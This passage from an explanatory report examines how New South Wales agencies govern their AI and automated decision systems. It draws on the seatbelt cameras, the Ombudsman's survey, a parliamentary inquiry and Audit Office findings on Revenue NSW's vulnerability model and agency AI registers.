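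The cameras began enforcing seatbelt laws in July 2024, using the equipment and processes of the state's existing mobile phone cameras. A private company provides the AI, which looks for patterns in each photograph and estimates whether it shows an offence. The system covers more than 100 million trips, and the agency aims to check nearly every driver in the state each year, which police could not do by hand.

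The AI filters the photographs, so nobody sees most of them. The agency promptly and permanently deletes those that show no sign of an offence. It crops the others to the relevant part and pixelates identifying details, sometimes including faces. Only trained and authorised staff can see them. At least three people review each possible offence before a fine goes out, and any of them can reject it. Trained officers at Revenue NSW make the final decision. A driver can then ask Revenue NSW for a review or take the matter to court.

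Before the launch, the agency asked the Monash University Accident Research Centre to model the benefits. The centre estimated that the cameras would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. The Audit Office reports that early data suggest more people are wearing seatbelts properly, but it gives no figures.

The human reviewers seem to make a difference. WhichCar reported that they had rejected more than 15% of the seatbelt offences the AI had flagged. Unlike the staff member who approved Revenue NSW's garnishee orders in bulk, these reviewers look at individual photographs.

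It is much harder to tell what the committee contributed, because the Audit Office credits Transport for NSW with the controls it describes and does not attribute any specific change to the committee. The agency developed the privacy controls with its lawyers and the state's Privacy Commissioner, and wrote them into the supplier's contract. It also identified early which laws had to change, so that Parliament could amend them in 2023, and it had earlier experience of using photographs to enforce road rules. If the cameras were among the dozen projects in Brookes's count, the committee must have asked for something, but his report does not name the projects.

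The cameras are therefore good evidence that an agency can build strong safeguards into an AI project, but weak evidence that the committee makes projects safer. By contrast, Queensland auditors criticised their state's handling of the ethical risks of similar cameras, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

The Audit Office also doesn't explain which part of the referral rule applied to the cameras. Under the 2022 version, either their cost or their risk could have required their referral to the committee. Under the 2024 version, Transport for NSW might have cited its three reviewers and the appeals process to rate the residual risk as mid-range, and so avoided referral.

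Those reviewers may not be permanent, as WhichCar also reported on a proposal to reduce human processing of camera fines, which critics feared would lead to wrongful fines on a large scale. Under the 2026 version, such a change to how the agency makes decisions would require a new assessment. A high or critical rating would send the cameras back to the committee, which could advise against removing the reviewers but could not prevent it.

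## What auditors, Parliament and researchers found

The AI Review Committee sees only the projects that agencies send it. In March 2024 the NSW Ombudsman published the results of the first attempt to find out how much automation agencies were using in total. The Auditor-General, who reports to Parliament, has since examined how agencies manage their AI.

### The map of automated decisions

The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, engaged researchers from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society to survey state agencies and local councils about systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Miller summarised the results at a NSW Parliament hearing three days after they were published. The agencies and councils had reported 275 systems, some of them only planned. Most of the systems neither made the final decision nor automated the whole process.

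The count depends on what agencies chose to report, so it may be too low. It also doesn't show what share of AI projects had gone through the framework. It includes council systems, which the framework has never covered, and Miller thought many of the other systems would not meet the framework's definition of AI.

The researchers examined a smaller sample in more detail and found that fewer than half of those systems had any legal input at the design stage. Miller was concerned that agencies treated automation as an IT project, when it was primarily a way of carrying out a function the law had given them. Revenue NSW had made the same mistake with its garnishee orders.

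Agencies had no duty to publish details of their systems, or to tell people when a system had helped to decide their case. Department heads did not necessarily know about every system in their departments, and few decisions to adopt one had gone to a minister. The study set out to establish that the systems existed, so it did not test whether any were fair or accurate.

### The parliamentary inquiry

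The chair of an upper house inquiry into AI asked Miller whether the framework was robust. Miller called it a "useful step forward" but "of limited value" as a comprehensive way of regulating AI and automated decisions. He said it applied only to new projects, and few of those met the criteria for outside review.

Daniel Roelink of the Department of Customer Service told the same hearing that the framework also covered existing systems, and the department later confirmed this in writing. Miller therefore seems to have understated the framework's formal scope. But if the Ombudsman's office, which had studied the subject for years, read the rules that way, some agencies probably did too.

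Another member, Sarah Kaine, asked whether ethics principles could have any effect if nobody checked that agencies applied them. Laura Christie of Digital NSW answered that her division had chosen to support agencies rather than "mark the homework". Kaine asked whether anyone was marking it, and Christie named the Auditor-General.

The Department of Education gave the inquiry the most favourable evidence about the framework. Martin Graham, a deputy secretary of the department, said the schools chatbot EduChat met all the framework's requirements and was on trial in 16 schools. The chatbot kept its data in the department's own systems, checked answers against the department's values and would not write a student's essay. The framework had not prevented a fairly ambitious project, though Graham was describing his own department's work.

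The inquiry reported in July 2024. According to iTnews' *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'*, the inquiry recommended a central Office of AI, a chief AI officer for the state with counterparts in each agency, a review of gaps in the law, and a permanent register of automated decision-making systems.

The government has since acted on several of these ideas. It set up the Office for AI, and its AI Operational Policy requires accountable officials and a central platform. The platform covers less than the register the inquiry wanted, because the policy excludes ordinary rule-based automation. Many of the 275 systems the Ombudsman mapped might therefore never appear on the platform.

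### Revenue NSW's tools after seven years

The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (October 2025) examined how the agency treats people who cannot pay their fines. Revenue NSW had introduced its AI tools in 2018. It checked them against the state's ethics principles in April 2021 but had not reassessed them against the framework since it took effect. The auditors acknowledged that it did not have to, but noted that the AI Ethics Policy suggested using the framework for periodic reviews and that expectations had changed since 2021.

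Revenue NSW's own tests found that one of the tools, the vulnerability model, had an overall accuracy of 97% in July 2021 and 83% in April 2025. The auditors don't explain the fall, which could come from changes in the debtors, the data or the testing method. Revenue NSW had set no accuracy target, so it had no standard for judging whether 83% was good enough. Its tests also didn't compare the model's results with its staff's judgement.

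Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this model. If 3% of debtors were vulnerable, a model that never identified anyone as vulnerable would be right 97% of the time. The most serious errors occur when the model misses vulnerable people, because they can stay in the queue for a garnishee order. A fresh assessment under the framework might have revealed this problem, and would at least have given the agency an opportunity to ask why accuracy had dropped.

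Revenue NSW regularly tested the model, reported the results to an internal committee, and reviewed its governance of AI in 2024. It had written a detailed risk assessment of its garnishee system in 2023, after the Ombudsman's reviews, but had not revisited it since. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reported that the auditors gave the agency until October 2026 to have a current risk assessment for every AI and automation tool and document how accurate it expected each to be.

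### From 357 tools to 15 projects

The Audit Office of NSW's *State finances 2025* (2025) dates the Auditor-General's annual report on controls at the 26 largest agencies to 29 October 2025. According to iTnews' *NSW auditor*, the auditors counted 357 AI tools at 21 of the 26 agencies, including some still in pilots. Fewer than half of the 21 had a formal AI policy or had worked AI into their existing rules, and 15 kept an inventory of their tools. Some of the others said they relied on the statewide ethics policy, which the auditors considered too general. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* reported that only a quarter of agencies had an AI strategy, and that the Auditor-General wanted better AI governance by June 2026.

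Gliddon (2026), in *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk*, covered the next controls report on 14 August 2026. For this one, the Audit Office of NSW chose ten agencies with the highest AI use or the most to gain from it, and looked at their arrangements more closely:

| What the agency had in place | Agencies (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Someone accountable for AI | 10 |
| Training in responsible use | 8 |
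| Regular reports to senior managers | 7 |
| A register of all its AI use | 6 |
| An AI strategy | 5 |
| An AI policy | 5 |
| AI-specific risks in its risk management | 5 |
| AI considered in its IT policies | 4 |
| AI considered in its procurement | 1 |

The share of agencies with a strategy apparently rose from a quarter in 2025 to half in 2026, but this may not reflect progress. The 2026 figure covers only agencies chosen for their AI use or potential, which are probably ahead of the rest.

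The other four agencies' registers listed only AI they had assessed under the framework. Most of the ten agencies did not track their AI costs centrally, even though suppliers increasingly charge by use, which makes bills hard to predict.

The auditors also examined 15 projects, ten of them below A$5 million and five above. Agencies had assessed 13 under the framework, and the other two were already in use when it began. Four of the 15 had no cyber risk assessment.

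### Why 13 of 15 is not a compliance rate

The 87% compliance rate in these figures may not hold for AI projects across agencies. It is based on only 15 projects, very few beside the 357 tools of the year before, and the auditors had picked the agencies for their AI use or potential. Even with a random sample of 15, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98% at the usual 95% confidence level.

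A register may also omit AI tools that the agency hasn't assessed. If an agency uses 40 tools but registers only the ten it has assessed, auditors who choose projects from the register would find that all of them had been assessed, and would miss the other 30. Agencies may have AI that they don't know about, too, such as a tool that a contractor uses on their behalf or a chatbot that staff use without approval.

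It is unclear whether the two older projects needed assessment. The Audit Office of NSW states that agencies did not have to apply the framework retrospectively, but also that they had to apply it throughout a system's life, which means assessing existing systems. Depending on which statement is followed, the agencies had either assessed every project that needed it or missed two. The auditors recommended that agencies assess "all required AI solutions" by 30 June 2027, which leaves some doubt about which solutions are required.

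The 13 assessments show that large agencies were using the framework on at least some of their projects, which the Ombudsman could not establish in 2024. But the 13 could include assessments that were done badly, or too late to change the project's design.

All of this happened before the AI Operational Policy replaced the AI Ethics Policy. The Office for AI told the auditors that the new policy would improve some of the matters they had raised. It should help with the registers, since an agency that lists only the AI it has assessed would now be breaking the rules. A later audit would have to check whether agencies comply.

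The Audit Office of NSW's *Audit Work Plan 2026–2029* (2026) lists a performance audit for 2026–27 on whether selected agencies have designed and run their AI systems to manage risks, monitor what the systems do and get the intended results. The August controls report still referred readers to the work plan for this audit. An audit on that list may not come out until the following financial year, which ends in June 2028. techpartner.news' *NSW Audit Office to look at IT systems, cyber security* described an audit of AI governance as planned or under way for 2025–26, so the work may already have slipped by a year.

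### How the criticisms hold up

Critics object that agencies assess themselves, that the committee's advice does not bind them, that the public learns little, and that breaking the rules carries no evident penalty.

The 2026 audit recorded whether agencies had done their self-assessments, but gave no results from redoing any to check the ratings. The nearest evidence comes from cybersecurity, which Christie had cited as a precedent for supporting agencies instead of marking their work. Agencies report each year on whether they meet the state's cybersecurity policy. For 2024–25, according to the Audit Office of NSW, only 33% reported meeting the requirements for protecting their systems, so agencies that assess themselves do sometimes admit failure. But when the auditors asked nine agencies for the evidence behind a sample of their ratings, four could not fully provide it. Ratings of AI projects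 may be less well supported, because a lower risk rating also spares the team a referral.

Miller complained that the committee reviewed relatively few projects. A veto would make no difference to a system the committee never saw, so the evidence has less bearing on whether its advice should be binding.

The criticism about publicity has the best support. Miller told NSW Parliament that a biased system can treat a whole group worse while each decision looks normal to the official who approves it and the person it affects. That person has no reason to complain, and the state's reviews and appeals depend on complaints. Miller had no strong view on a central register, but he wanted people to know when automation had helped make a decision that materially affected them, to get an explanation they could understand, and to be able to challenge the result, perhaps by having a human decide again.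 The Office for AI may learn from the new platform which systems agencies are using, but registering a system does not inform the people whose cases it helps decide.

The Information Commissioner, Rachel McCallum, suggested changing the state's freedom of information law so that agencies would have to disclose more about their AI and her office could audit them every year. Paul Lakatos of the state's anti-corruption commission warned that people who know how investigators find evidence can get around their methods. This risk justifies keeping some fraud detection secret, but it is a weak reason to withhold information about a system that decides who gets a fine.

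The framework carries no fines, but agencies face other pressure to follow it. Miller said clear standards would make his job easier. If agencies had to test every system for bias before using it, he said, skipping the test would itself be maladministration, and he would not need to prove that the system was biased. The Auditor-General can also set deadlines, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee checks whether agencies carried out the recommendations they accepted from performance audits. Christie said her department would consider a stronger intervention if it saw significant harm where agencies had not used the framework.

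All of these remedies depend on someone checking, and Christie's would come only after the harm was done. Revenue NSW wrote its garnishee risk assessment after years of pressure from the Ombudsman, then let it go out of date. Outside pressure can evidently get an assessment done, but it may have to continue to keep the assessment current.

### The case for leaving it to agencies

At its first-year rate of a dozen assessments, the central committee would need about 30 years to review the 357 tools counted in 2025. Many of those tools presumably do minor jobs, such as summarising documents, and their risks don't justify weeks of outside review. Letting agencies assess these tools themselves leaves the committee more time for the few that could do serious harm. It also lets a department start small and learn, as Education did with its 16 schools.

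Christie told NSW Parliament that responsibility for AI ultimately rests with the agencies that use it. If a central office had to approve each system, an agency could use the approval to deflect blame when something went wrong. The agency also knows its own legislation and clients best. Miller criticised the framework but was sceptical of a general AI Act and preferred to fix gaps in existing law.

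All ten agencies in the 2026 audit had made someone accountable for AI, but four had no complete list of their AI systems. In those four, the accountable person could have been responsible for systems they had never heard of. The argument about responsibility is strong, but it assumes that the people in charge know what they are responsible for. Agencies also can't self-assess a system that nobody has identified, however good the questionnaire is.

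### Influence on other governments

According to Christie, NSW was the first Australian government to adopt a framework of this kind. She told the inquiry that NSW was leading work with the federal government on a national framework for AI assurance. The national framework followed in 2024, and iTnews described the NSW framework as a foundation for it. Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have also drawn on the NSW framework for their own schemes.

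This is good evidence that other officials found the framework useful as a model, but not that it makes AI safer. The national framework came out more than a year before the Auditor-General's October 2025 reports, so its drafters could not have relied on those findings. The NSW framework was also the obvious one to copy because it came first. NSW has since replaced the questionnaire at the centre of its original framework.

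The national framework, which NSW helped to write, calls for care with AI in procurement documents and contracts, but this part is not mandatory for NSW agencies. Christie told the inquiry that guidance on buying generative AI would be ready by mid-2024. Two years later, the Audit Office of NSW found that only one of the ten agencies it examined had considered AI in its procurement.
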